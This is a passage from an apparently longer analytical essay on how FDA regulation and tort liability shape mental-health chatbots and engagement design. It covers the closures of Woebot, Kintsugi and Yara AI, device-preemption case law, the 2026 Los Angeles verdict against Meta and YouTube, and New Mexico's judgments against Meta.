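The public could use Woebot without a prescription, and the FDA had never authorised it. Woebot Health also wanted to sell a prescription version, WB001, for postpartum depression. In May 2021 it announced that the FDA had designated WB001 a "breakthrough" device, a designation that gives a company more contact with FDA staff and priority review. To sell the device, the company still has to get the FDA's permission through one of three main routes.

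| Route | Products it suits | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Those similar to a device already legally on sale | Substantial equivalence to that device |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | That general rules, and usually some written for that kind of device, are enough to make it safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | The riskiest devices, such as many implants | Reasonable assurance that this particular device is safe and effective, usually from clinical trials |

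A successful De Novo application also creates a category that later companies can cite in a 510(k). Pear Therapeutics created one in 2017 with reSET, an app that delivers behavioural therapy for substance use disorder, so WB001 may not have needed a new category.

The FDA did clear another company's app for the same condition, postpartum depression. According to the MGH Center for Women's Mental Health's *FDA Clears Digital Therapeutic for the Treatment of Postpartum Depression*, 82 of 95 people who used the app, MamaLift Plus, improved by a clinically meaningful amount, compared with 11 of 46 who used a sham app. The figures come from the company's press release, but they suggest that the FDA did not require a very large trial.

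Woebot Health had finished one trial of WB001 in August 2021, according to its register entry, Woebot Health's *Postpartum Depression Pivotal Test* (2020). It began another in November 2022, this time double-blind and with diagnosed patients. It ended that trial in May 2023, having enrolled seven patients. Woebot Health's *Study Evaluating the Efficacy and Safety of a Digital Therapeutic* (2022) gives the reason as "Internal company decision".

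### Darcy's explanation

Woebot Health told users in April 2025 that it would retire the app, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). They had until 30 June to download their conversations. Darcy explained the closure in an interview for STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025), arguing that AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it.

*What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025), which draws on an interview with Darcy, reports that the cost of authorisation was already a problem when Woebot only followed scripts. When the company tried to work out how to add generative AI, it found that the FDA had published no guidance on testing products built on large language models. Darcy closed the app and kept a team of nine to build something else, which they intend to keep outside the FDA's jurisdiction.

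Woebot had been available for eight years without the FDA's authorisation, and Darcy does not seem to have claimed that the agency ordered it off the market. The company lacked permission to sell Woebot as a treatment that doctors could prescribe and insurers might pay for. The FDA's requirements can therefore explain the closure only if the company could not, or would not, support itself with the version it was already free to offer.

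### Payment, competition and old technology

Cost alone doesn't explain why Woebot Health gave up on FDA authorisation. Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) puts the typical cost of a De Novo application at around $5 million and Woebot Health's total fundraising at $123.5 million. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get FDA authorisation, so it has some interest in making the process look manageable, but even an application costing three times as much would have used only about an eighth of the money Woebot Health raised. The company must also have doubted that authorisation would bring in enough revenue.

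Woebot Health had good grounds for doubt. Pear had three authorised products and had gone public at a valuation of $1.6 billion, but then reported $12.7 million in revenue against $136 million in expenses and filed for bankruptcy in April 2023. Woebot Health stopped its trial the next month. The timing may be a coincidence, but anyone deciding that spring whether to pay for an FDA trial would have known about Pear.

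Other companies with FDA-authorised products did no better. Akili, which made a prescription video game for ADHD, had quarterly revenue of $114,000 against expenses of $15.3 million. Better Therapeutics dismissed all its staff eight months after the FDA authorised its diabetes app. According to Innolitics, these companies struggled because the FDA and insurers want different evidence. The FDA wants controlled trials before a product goes on sale, while insurers want proof that it works in ordinary clinics. A company can collect that proof only once the product is on sale, and by then it has often spent its money on the trials.

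Cooper and colleagues attribute Woebot's closure partly to competition from chatbots that used language models and did not seek FDA approval. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the second WB001 trial began. Users could talk to it about anything, which made Woebot's scripted conversations seem dated. Researchers at Dartmouth have since tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot that uses generative AI. According to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), it was the first such chatbot to produce clinical results in a published trial.

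Competition and regulation are hard to separate as reasons for Woebot's closure. A company that promised no treatment could release a language model chatbot immediately, while Woebot Health, which wanted to promise treatment, had no way of knowing what tests the FDA would accept. A clinical psychologist told Cooper and colleagues that with a language model "you don't really know exactly how the bot is going to respond", unlike with a scripted chatbot that follows branching logic. The scripted version of Woebot was therefore easier to test, but users had less reason to choose it.

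Darcy's explanation is probably right about the treatment Woebot Health wanted to sell, but it is less convincing about the app the company closed. The company could have rebuilt Woebot on a language model and offered it for stress and low mood, as competitors did. Without the FDA's requirements, it would have saved money and time, but it would still have faced reluctant insurers and competition from the free version of ChatGPT. Darcy was also objecting to regulation that applies before a product is sold, and nothing in Aguilar's account suggests that the company feared lawsuits from users.

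### Kintsugi's unfinished application

The law played a larger part in what happened to Kintsugi, a Californian start-up whose software looked for signs of depression and anxiety in about 20 seconds of speech. It analysed how people spoke rather than what they said. Kintsugi closed in early 2026 after seven years, without having obtained FDA authorisation.

Kintsugi, which made software to detect depression, ran out of money while it waited to make its final submission to the FDA, according to Hart (2026), in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*. The agency had not rejected the software. Kintsugi's founder, Grace Chang, told Hart that the company had spent a lot of time teaching the regulator about AI, and federal government shutdowns added to the delay. Chang's slides on the FDA's website, *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, list four hour-long formal meetings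 with the agency between 2022 and 2025, about a year apart. They covered matters such as what to compare the software with, how accurate it had to be, and how to design the trials. Innolitics puts Kintsugi's spending on regulatory work at $16 million, out of the $30 million that Chang says went into the company.

Innolitics thinks Kintsugi might have survived if it had called the software a wellness tool or added a disclaimer, "like so many others". That seems doubtful, because the FDA's reasoning against Whoop would apply at least as strongly to software that detects depression, however the maker described it. Woebot Health had a legal product to fall back on, but Kintsugi's main product needed authorisation for the use that made it valuable.

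The FDA had reason to be careful, however. Chang's slides discuss a lower bound of 75 per cent for both sensitivity (the share of depressed people the software flags) and specificity (the share of other people it doesn't flag). Suppose software with those rates screened 1,000 patients, of whom 100 were depressed. It would flag 75 of the depressed patients and 225 of the others, so three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong. A doctor could still use such a tool to decide whom to question further, but an employer or insurer might misuse it.

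Chang put only part of the blame on the FDA. The slides describe the process as "thoughtful and rigorous" and include requests for more staff and faster feedback, as well as a complaint that Medicare's payment decisions often come years after clearance. In a closing letter, *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, Chang cited timing, luck and a "distressed market". A company with more patient investors might have finished the application, but Kintsugi probably would not have run out of money when it did if it could have started selling in 2022.

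Kintsugi released most of its work for anyone to use but kept back software that detects synthetic voices, a capability it discovered while training its models on artificial speech. Hart notes that the software could be lucrative and that the FDA does not regulate it.

### Yara AI's decision to stop

Yara AI closed in November 2025, and its founder, the technology executive Joe Braidwood, said he had come to think the product was dangerous. He had started the company with Richard Stott, a clinical psychologist. Yara offered emotional support through language models, with filters and a second system to monitor the conversations. Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025) quotes Braidwood's view that AI becomes "Not just inadequate. Dangerous." when someone in crisis reaches out.

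Braidwood told Lazzaro (2025), in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*, that nothing alarming had ever happened on Yara. News from elsewhere worried him, including a teenager's suicide that the parents blame on ChatGPT, and finally OpenAI's estimate that over a million people a week express suicidal thoughts to its chatbot. He also could not separate everyday stress from clinical need, because users move between them and may not know which they have. Yara had tried switching between a mode for emotional support and one that steered people towards help as quickly as possible.

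Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025 and is now one of seven states with such bans (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). Braidwood said the Illinois law made it harder to raise money because his company had to show investors that it would not "sleepwalk into liability". This is better evidence of a deterrent effect than anything in the Woebot story, because a founder is describing how liability affected his own funding.

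But Yara had run out of money in July, a month before Illinois acted. It had raised less than $1 million and had only a few thousand users, and many of the people it hoped to attract were using ChatGPT. A venture capital fund was interested, but Braidwood was reluctant to pitch to it because of his doubts about safety. The Illinois law may have made a rescue less likely, but it can't have caused the shortage of money, and Braidwood might well have stopped without it.

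If Braidwood was right about the danger, fear of liability encouraged the right decision. It is harder to say whether users are safer, because some will have moved to general chatbots. Braidwood expected this, and when he closed Yara, he published its mode-switching software and templates for putting stricter limits on those chatbots.

### How little protection authorisation buys

FDA authorisation sometimes protects companies from lawsuits, which makes it more worth seeking. A 1976 federal law bars states from setting safety requirements for a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Lawyers call it preemption when federal law displaces state law in this way. The Supreme Court treats a state court's award of damages as a kind of requirement, because it in effect requires the maker to design or label the product differently. The extent of a company's protection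 depends on the route it took through the FDA.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued over a pacemaker that had failed and left her needing emergency surgery. Medtronic had put it on the market through a 510(k). The Supreme Court let her case go ahead because the FDA's 510(k) review had assessed whether the pacemaker was equivalent to older ones and had not required any particular design. A jury could therefore find the design defective without contradicting the FDA. The Court noted that a 510(k) review took the agency about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval.

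*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) reached the opposite result for a device that had premarket approval, a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that because the FDA required Medtronic to make the catheter almost exactly as approved, a state jury could not require a safer one. Patients can still sue if the company violated the FDA's requirements. Justice Ginsburg dissented because she did not believe Congress had meant to take away so many injured people's right to sue.

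A therapy chatbot would most likely go through the FDA's 510(k) or De Novo process. After *Lohr*, 510(k) clearance gives a company little protection from lawsuits. The Supreme Court has not ruled on De Novo, but under the reasoning of the two cases, a company would need to point to a specific FDA requirement that the lawsuit would contradict. Premarket approval offers the strongest protection, but a company generally needs further approval for changes that affect safety or effectiveness, which is less practical for a language model than for a catheter.

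For a company like Woebot Health, authorisation adds millions to the cost of a wellbeing feature and does little to reduce expected liability. It may even increase liability, because the company has to state in writing that its product treats an illness. Authorisation could still help persuade a jury that the company had been careful, and the clinical trials might reveal dangers in time to fix them. Neither benefit is nearly as valuable as the protection from liability that Medtronic got in *Riegel*.

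### The November 2025 committee meeting

Four months after Woebot closed, the FDA took up the question Darcy had complained about. On 6 November 2025 its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, held a public meeting on generative AI devices for mental health. According to Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025), the discussion centred on a hypothetical product, a chatbot built on a language model that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depressive disorder. The committee made recommendations on the evidence a company should have before selling the product, how to monitor it afterwards, what its label should include, and how it should fit into a patient's care.

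Chang argued there that the process was too burdensome. Yujan Shrestha of Innolitics proposed that companies submit less evidence before a product goes on sale and collect much more afterward. He argued that a trial tests an AI system at one point in time, but the system can get worse as its patients change, and only continuous monitoring would catch this. He also conceded the main objection, that a maker has little incentive to keep paying for studies once its product is on sale, so the FDA asks for more evidence at the start.

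The agency has done little in public since then. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, Moen (2026), who writes for a company that makes a mental health app, found no guidance on the subject and no second meeting as of 29 September 2026. The FDA's August discussion paper covers all generative AI devices and sets no rules. Moen also reports that none of the 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the agency's list is a generative AI product for a mental health condition. The FDA still clears more conventional software, such as a prescription app for some symptoms of schizophrenia in July 2026. But a company that wants to do what Darcy had in mind now knows only a little more about the evidence it would need.

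### What experts expect of companies that promise more

Cooper and colleagues, who design wellbeing tools based on language models, wanted a standard of responsibility that was easier to meet than the FDA's. They began with 18 interviews, which produced little agreement beyond the comparison with supplements and over-the-counter drugs. They then spent months on the policy documents and asked nine experts to criticise a draft framework. Six of the experts were new to the study, and most of those six were clinicians.

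The reading also includes comparisons with primary care and yoga instruction. A primary care provider who offers a treatment has to make sure the patient benefits, or else find another treatment or refer the patient to a specialist. A yoga instructor teaches something that can improve health but doesn't guarantee that any student will benefit.

If a tool came with a guarantee of relief for a particular condition, the experts mainly wanted proof that it was safe and effective, and they wanted it to be available to everyone who needed it. If the guarantee was only that healthy people would feel better, they cared less about whether the tool worked and more about whether people would use it in place of a doctor or their friends. Most thought adults with honest information about this second kind of tool were responsible for how they used it.

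Some of the experts objected to letting companies take on less responsibility by guaranteeing less. They thought a tool that offered so little was not responsibly designed, and that under such light regulation something was bound to go wrong. Many of the clinicians also called it "non-negotiable" that wellbeing tools include a proper suicide risk assessment and a guaranteed referral to care.

They disagreed most about tools that help many people and endanger a few. A psychiatric nurse practitioner compared them to lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder that causes a serious and sometimes fatal skin reaction in about one patient in 1,000. Doctors prescribe it anyway, after explaining the risk. A health technology researcher was uneasy about applying this reasoning to a chatbot that had allegedly encouraged a boy to kill himself, and asked whether "for most people, it's fine" was the best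 anyone could do.

The experts, whom the researchers found largely through their own contacts, were giving opinions about what companies ought to do. Those opinions don't show what companies do when the law requires more of them. Nearly all the experts wanted every tool to have an "active ingredient", meaning a method with evidence behind it, such as the CBT in Woebot. None of them gave a tool without one as an example of responsible design. Several cited social media as a warning. They said the platforms had given people something they enjoyed without understanding why they enjoyed it, and only later discovered how much of the engagement came from polarisation and anger.

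## The jury verdict against Meta and YouTube over engagement design

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman through designs that kept her on Instagram and YouTube as a child. Court papers call her K.G.M., and reporters use her first name, Kaley. Her case did not rest on a broken promise, which suggests that a company can be held liable for keeping people scrolling even if it promises them nothing. According to the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), which let the case go to trial, Meta did not dispute that neither Kaley nor her mother had ever seen a statement about Instagram's safety.

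### How design claims got past Section 230

Section 230 had long made it hard to bring lawsuits over social media to trial, because the harm usually involved something another user had posted. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit to get around the law. Three young men had died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car ran off the road at more than 100 miles an hour and hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat to record their speed with a filter that displayed it. The parents of two of the men sued Snap for negligent design, alleging that young users believed the app would reward them for going faster than 100.

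Section 230 protects an online service when a claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The court held that the parents' claim did not treat Snap this way, because it concerned Snap's duty as a manufacturer to make a reasonably safe product. Snap could have met that duty by removing the filter, without changing or deleting anything its users posted. The court allowed the parents to try to prove that Snap had been negligent, but did not decide whether it had been.

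Thousands of people have since sued Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok over the design of their platforms. Judge Carolyn Kuhl oversees the California state cases in Los Angeles, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers oversees the federal ones in Oakland. Both judges use bellwethers, test cases that help the two sides estimate what the rest are worth.

Infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts so that a feed never ends, is harder to separate from content than the speed filter, which encouraged people to drive fast. If infinite scroll harms people, it does so by getting them to look at more of what others have posted, and Meta argued that Section 230 therefore protected it. Kuhl disagreed in November 2025. She held that a feature can itself cause harm even if it works by impelling someone to keep consuming harmful content, and that a jury should decide whether it had done so here. Kaley had testified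 that infinite scroll harmed her and that autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, contributed to her addiction. In a 2024 order, Kuhl had ruled out challenges to some other features under Section 230.

In November 2023, Gonzalez Rogers held that Section 230 protects a company's decision to make a feed endless, though she allowed other claims, such as those about weak parental controls and age checks. Two judges applying the same federal law in the same state had therefore reached opposite conclusions about endless feeds, one of the main features in Kaley's case.

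### Kaley's account and the companies' defence

Kaley was 20 at the time of the trial and had started using YouTube at six. She began using Instagram at 11, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), or at nine, according to the Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026). Both ages are below Meta's minimum of 13.

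She testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had, and that she withdrew from her friends and family. She developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance, as she compared herself with others and used beauty filters. She said that cyberbullying made her feel bad, but being away from social media made her feel worse.

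Her lawyers blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications, beauty filters, and the algorithms that recommend what to watch next. They also used the companies' own engagement metrics, which helped to show that the companies had wanted children to stay on their platforms. YouTube had aimed for more than a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. According to an internal Meta memo, 11-year-olds were four times more likely to return to Instagram than to rival apps. A company like Banter's might collect only figures like these, which seem harmless compared with a study of users' mental health.

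Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that the company does not design its platforms to maximise the time people spend on them. He also asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. Two jurors said afterwards that his testimony "didn't sit well with us" and that he had seemed to change parts of it.

The companies mainly disputed causation. They pointed to records of physical and emotional abuse in the plaintiff's home, and to her father's departure when she was three. They said that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems, that nobody had diagnosed her with an addiction, and that scientists had not shown that social media causes mental illness.

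When the jury considered punitive damages, Google's lawyer listed YouTube's wellbeing features, including parental controls, notification limits and "quiet hours", some of them more than a decade old. Kaley's lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, called such tools "band-aids" that did too little. He does not seem to have argued that Google, by offering them, took on a duty it would not otherwise have had, as the golf course in *Sall* did with its air horn. The jury still awarded punitive damages against Google, but nothing suggests that the features made its position worse.

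### The verdict form, question by question

Kaley had two claims left by the time of the trial, negligence and negligent failure to warn. The jurors completed a form for each company, and the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) has the same seven questions as the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). In substance they were:

1. Was the company negligent in designing or operating its platform?
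2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming Kaley?
3. Did the company know, or should it have known, that the platform was likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way?
4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realise this?
5. Did it fail to give an adequate warning?
6. Would a reasonable platform company have given a warning or instructions for safe use?
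7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in harming Kaley?

The jury answered yes to all seven questions for both Meta and YouTube. The first two answers establish negligence, and the other five establish failure to warn. A yes to question 2 or question 7 was enough for the jury to consider damages.

The jury found the companies negligent in design or operation, but Exlitem reports that it blamed them only for not warning people. The difference matters because a company liable only for failing to warn could add a prominent warning and leave infinite scroll alone, while a company that was negligent in its design has to change the design or expect to keep paying for it. Michigan Public overstates the verdict by reporting that the jury found the apps to be defective products. Kaley's remaining claims were for negligence, and the verdict form had no question about defects.

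In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*, the jury set Kaley's damages at $3 million (Question A) and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube (Question B). The form listed only these two companies and required their shares to total 100 per cent. The split therefore does not show how much the jurors blamed her childhood, or TikTok and Snapchat, whose owners had settled with her before the trial.

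In questions C and D, the jury had to decide whether each company had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", which Kaley had to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for her other claims. The jury again answered yes for both. After another 40 minutes of deliberation, it added $3 million in punitive damages, split in the same proportions. Meta's total was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million.

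The jurors voted 10–2 on negligence, foreseeability and harm, and 9–3 on the damages and how to divide them. A civil verdict in California requires nine of twelve votes, so the award passed with the minimum.

### Causation, free speech and Section 230 on appeal

On 9 June 2026 Kuhl refused to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. She found substantial evidence that the design of both platforms had harmed Kaley "regardless of" what she saw there, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. She also noted that the jurors had repeatedly been told not to consider content, according to Sunil's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) quotes Google as saying it would appeal too.

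Kaley did not have to separate the effect of Instagram completely from the effect of a painful childhood. The companies' negligence needed only to be a substantial factor in her harm, and a child who is already unhappy can be made more so. This weakens the objection that nobody can separate the two effects, and appeal courts are also reluctant to overrule juries on questions of fact. However, the verdict is very weak evidence about teenagers in general, because it concerned one person and two of the twelve jurors were not persuaded.

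Meta argued that arranging other people's posts is expression protected by the First Amendment, much like editing a newspaper. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court treated some curation of feeds as protected expression. Kuhl answered that endless scrolling affects how people use a platform whatever the posts contain. Kuhl's reasoning is convincing for autoplay, infinite scroll and the timing of notifications, but less so for recommendations, because a company that recommends a video has chosen it over other content.

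The companies' best argument probably rests on Section 230. According to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP, Meta argued after the verdict that Kaley's addiction came from messages, likes and photos that other people had posted. Infinite scroll can do harm only in combination with content, because people would not keep scrolling through a feed that bored them. Kuhl responded that Section 230 does not protect a company merely because the harm would not have happened without someone else's content. That seems a fair reading of the law, but Gonzalez Rogers's treatment of endless feeds shows that a careful judge can disagree.

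Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, also objects in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* that product liability law developed for physical products and physical injuries. He told the Daily Journal in July that he was putting little weight on the trials until the appeal courts had ruled. Advocates of an open internet worry that design liability will lead platforms to restrict lawful speech, though Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* argues that the law can regulate design while protecting speech.

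### The trials that followed

The second Los Angeles plaintiff, a Florida boy known as R.K.C., settled with Google, TikTok and Snap but dropped his claims against Meta in July, days before jury selection, without any payment from the company. The Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026) reports Meta's argument that his case was weak because he had opened his accounts about six months before he sued and averaged 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram and 1.9 on Facebook.

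Jessica Nall, a technology litigator, explained in the same article why those numbers matter. A plaintiff who uses an app for a few minutes a day will struggle to blame infinite scroll and has to point to harmful content they saw, which lets the company raise Section 230 as a defense. Heavy users have stronger claims about design. If Nall is right, a company's legal exposure grows with the time young people spend on its platform, which its engagement team is trying to increase.

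The next time it faced trial, Meta settled during jury selection, on 30 October, with K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi. MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026) reports that K.D.B. and a 16-year-old, S.J., were continuing against Snap, the only remaining defendant.

In the federal cases, about 1,200 school districts want the companies to pay the costs of a mental health crisis among pupils. The first district due for trial, Breathitt County in Kentucky, settled with YouTube, Snap and TikTok, and then with Meta on 21 May, before a jury could decide its case, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Settles First Case Over School Costs Tied to Youth Mental Health* (2026). The next trial, involving six districts, is due in February 2027, Education Week (2026) reports.

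The states' case against Meta opened in Oakland on 18 August and lasted eight days. Meta then agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Losing could have cost it as much as $1.4 trillion (Maxwell, *Meta Agrees to $17 Billion Settlement In Social Media Addiction Lawsuit*, 2026), though a court was very unlikely to award several times what Meta earns in a year. When the California Attorney General announced the settlement, it still needed a judge's approval. The states had accused Meta of both misleading the public and designing features that drive compulsive use, so we can't tell how much of the money was for engagement design.

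### What Meta agreed to change

The settlement also requires Meta to change Instagram and Facebook for users under 18. GBH (2026) reports that Meta must limit these users to two hours a day across both platforms and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta must also adopt a more accurate way of identifying minors. Livermore Vine adds that Meta must respond to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

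The features that Kaley's lawyers attacked mostly survive, as a critic of the deal named Rubinowitz complained to Techopedia.

| Feature | Treatment for under-18s in the settlement |
|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | Stays, within the two-hour limit |
| Autoplay | Stays, with prompts showing how to turn it off |
| Notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.; silenced from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m., typical school hours |
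| Recommendations | Stay, with an option to have a feed that is not personalised |
| Likes and reactions | Hidden |
| Beauty filters | Stay |

These changes are terms of a legal settlement, so they are directly connected to the litigation, although Meta presented them as building on its earlier efforts. They are also plainly wellbeing features, and the threat of liability got Meta to agree to build them. This is the opposite of the perverse case, in which liability discourages such features. But the states could demand specific features in return for dropping a very large claim, and a company deciding on its own whether to add a time limit has no such bargain to make.

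Rubinowitz called the $17 billion a "toll" that lets Meta carry on as before, and noted that Meta's shares rose on the news. This is too harsh, because a two-hour limit and a nightly block reduce use directly, whatever the feed looks like. But within the reported limits on hours and features, Meta's staff could still measure success by time spent.

The settlement does not bind Google, Snap or TikTok, but its daily limit falls to one hour if other social media platforms also agree to limits. A platform that cuts teenagers off after an hour may lose them to rivals that do not.

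### Whether engagement still pays

The $6 million in damages is trivial for these companies. Waughn (2026), a lawyer at Armstrong Teasdale, puts 2025 revenue at $200.97 billion for Meta and $402.84 billion for Google. At those rates, Meta takes in enough revenue to cover its $4.2 million share in about 11 minutes, and Google its $1.8 million share in under three. Waughn thinks the finding of liability matters more than the damages because other plaintiffs can use it as a roadmap.

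Michigan Public counted about 2,000 pending lawsuits connected to Kaley's. If a quarter of them ended in awards of $6 million each, the total would be $3 billion, and Meta's 70 per cent share would be about 1 per cent of its revenue for one year. The states' settlement is larger, with a maximum of $17.1 billion according to Stocktonia, but it is spread over ten years. The yearly maximum of $1.71 billion is less than 1 per cent of Meta's annual revenue. Meta can afford both, and removing the features that keep people scrolling could well cost it more, because they also produce return visits and space for advertisements.

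Most of this money is also for what the companies have already done. If Meta removed infinite scroll tomorrow, Kaley would keep her award and the pending lawsuits would continue. A company has a reason to change its design only if it expects new users to sue over it and win.

In the earlier table of invented figures, the engagement project earned $6 million a year after costs and added ten serious harms. At $5 million a payment, the chance that a serious harm leads to a payment would have to rise from the 1 per cent assumed there to 12 per cent before the project stopped being worthwhile. Kaley's verdict surely raises the real chance for companies with many young users, but R.K.C. got nothing from Meta, and a successful appeal on Section 230 could undo most of that increase.

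The verdict shows that a company can be liable for engagement design even if it promised no one a benefit, but it does not show that designing for engagement is now the more expensive choice. A company that makes promises can also face claims for breaking them. The day before Kaley's verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms.

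Lawyers have started to advise companies differently. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026) advises clients to audit their products for features that a plaintiff might call addictive, and to document the safety considerations behind each design decision. This gives product teams a legal reason to think about wellbeing before launch. It may also produce a lot of paperwork about features that nobody changes, and a plaintiff could later use that paperwork to prove the company knew of a danger.

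The same firm recommends age checks and limits on personalised feeds for minors. These measures may be the cheapest response. Question 3 on the verdict form concerned danger to minors, and the settlement's limits apply only to people under 18. A company could therefore offer a carefully designed version of its product to teenagers and leave the adult version unchanged.

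## New Mexico's case against Meta and the use of internal wellbeing research

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta, which decided half of the state's case. On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the other half, ordering Meta to pay a further $567 million and to change how Facebook and Instagram work for children in the state. His 68-page judgment, the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), relies repeatedly on Meta's studies of its own teenage users. Haven's company also risked having its research used against it when it surveyed people about their panic attacks.

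### 75,000 violations at $5,000 each

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, alleging that it had presented its platforms as safe for children despite repeated warnings from its own employees. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the state challenged Meta's statements and design decisions and, because of Section 230, avoided suing it as a publisher of other people's posts.

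The jury heard the claims about Meta's statements, which were brought under the state's Unfair Practices Act. After deciding that Meta had misled young users about risk, the jurors were instructed to count violations by the number of people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. They counted 75,000 and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. Their count equals roughly two-fifths of Instagram's average monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state between 2018 and 2024, which was about 180,000.

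Counting violations differently can produce a far larger penalty. In a separate New Mexico case about privacy, a jury found in September 2026 that 26 statements by Meta and its leaders were misleading. The jury multiplied those statements by the number of people in the state who might have seen them and reached more than 43 million violations. The judge set the penalty at $25 billion, according to *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026). The lawyers interviewed for the article expect Meta to argue that only people who actually saw the statements should count.

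If even a tenth of that penalty survives, Meta will have paid more in New Mexico for reassuring the public than for designing for engagement. This gives companies a strong reason to say less. However, both juries punished statements they considered misleading, and an accurate statement about the same risks would not have exposed Meta to these penalties.

### Public nuisance and the polluting factory

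Biedscheid heard the second half of the case in May without a jury. The state argued that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public. Pollution is a public nuisance if it kills the fish in a river where anyone may fish, but not merely because it spoils a stream for fifty landowners. New Mexico courts have applied the doctrine to a junkyard's smoke and to a sewage plant that contaminated groundwater. In 1940 the state's Supreme Court applied it to someone practising medicine without the necessary skill, so a nuisance need not involve land.

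Meta compared itself to a polluting factory, hoping to limit what Judge Biedscheid could order. It argued that a court may make such a factory stop its emissions and repair the damage, but may not close it, obstruct production or charge the owner for unrelated illnesses. Biedscheid agreed and used the comparison against Meta. He treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertising as its products, and psychological harm to children and their sexual exploitation as the pollution. In his view, this pollution reached the public because schools, hospitals and the police had to deal with the results. A psychiatrist testified that children in crisis were sleeping in emergency room hallways while they waited for a psychiatric bed.

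Meta pointed out that poverty, violence and many other factors also damage teenagers' mental health, and that more American teenagers use YouTube every day (73 per cent) than Instagram (50 per cent). Biedscheid accepted both facts but held that Meta still had to remedy its share of the harm. He reduced the fund because other companies were also responsible, and limited spending to five years instead of the fifteen proposed by the state's expert. Treatment accounts for $420 million of the $567 million fund.

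Zweifel-Keegan explains in *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* that the jury's penalty punishes past conduct, while the money for the fund is like the cost of cleaning up polluted land.

### What Meta's own research proved

Biedscheid used Meta's internal documents mainly to show what the company knew and intended. A May 2020 presentation called "Teen Fundamentals" summarised neuroscience and nearly 80 of Meta's studies of its own products. It described teenagers as "very vulnerable" because of their immature frontal cortex, and approval as a huge reward for them. One slide had arrows leading from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent".

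| Internal document | What it reported | What the judge took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Report, 2018 | Autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications were "addictive-like" | Meta knew of the problem early |
| Safety review, June 2019 | 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers | Recommendations helped predators find children |
| "Teen Fundamentals", May 2020 | Fewer notifications meant less time spent | Meta designed features to keep teenagers on the app |
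| "Late Night Use", August 2022 | 18.3% of weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use | Teenagers were using Instagram in harmful ways |
| "Youth Well-being", June 2023 | Engagement had an especially strong influence on what teenagers saw | Meta optimised for engagement even with teenagers |

"Late Night Use" also reported that 7.4 per cent of teenage users were on Instagram at hours that probably displaced sleep. If the same share applied to New Mexico's monthly users, that would be around 13,000 teenagers. Meta itself submitted the presentation as an exhibit, perhaps to show that it took the problem seriously, but the judge cited it in finding that Meta had designed its platforms to maximise the time people spent on them.

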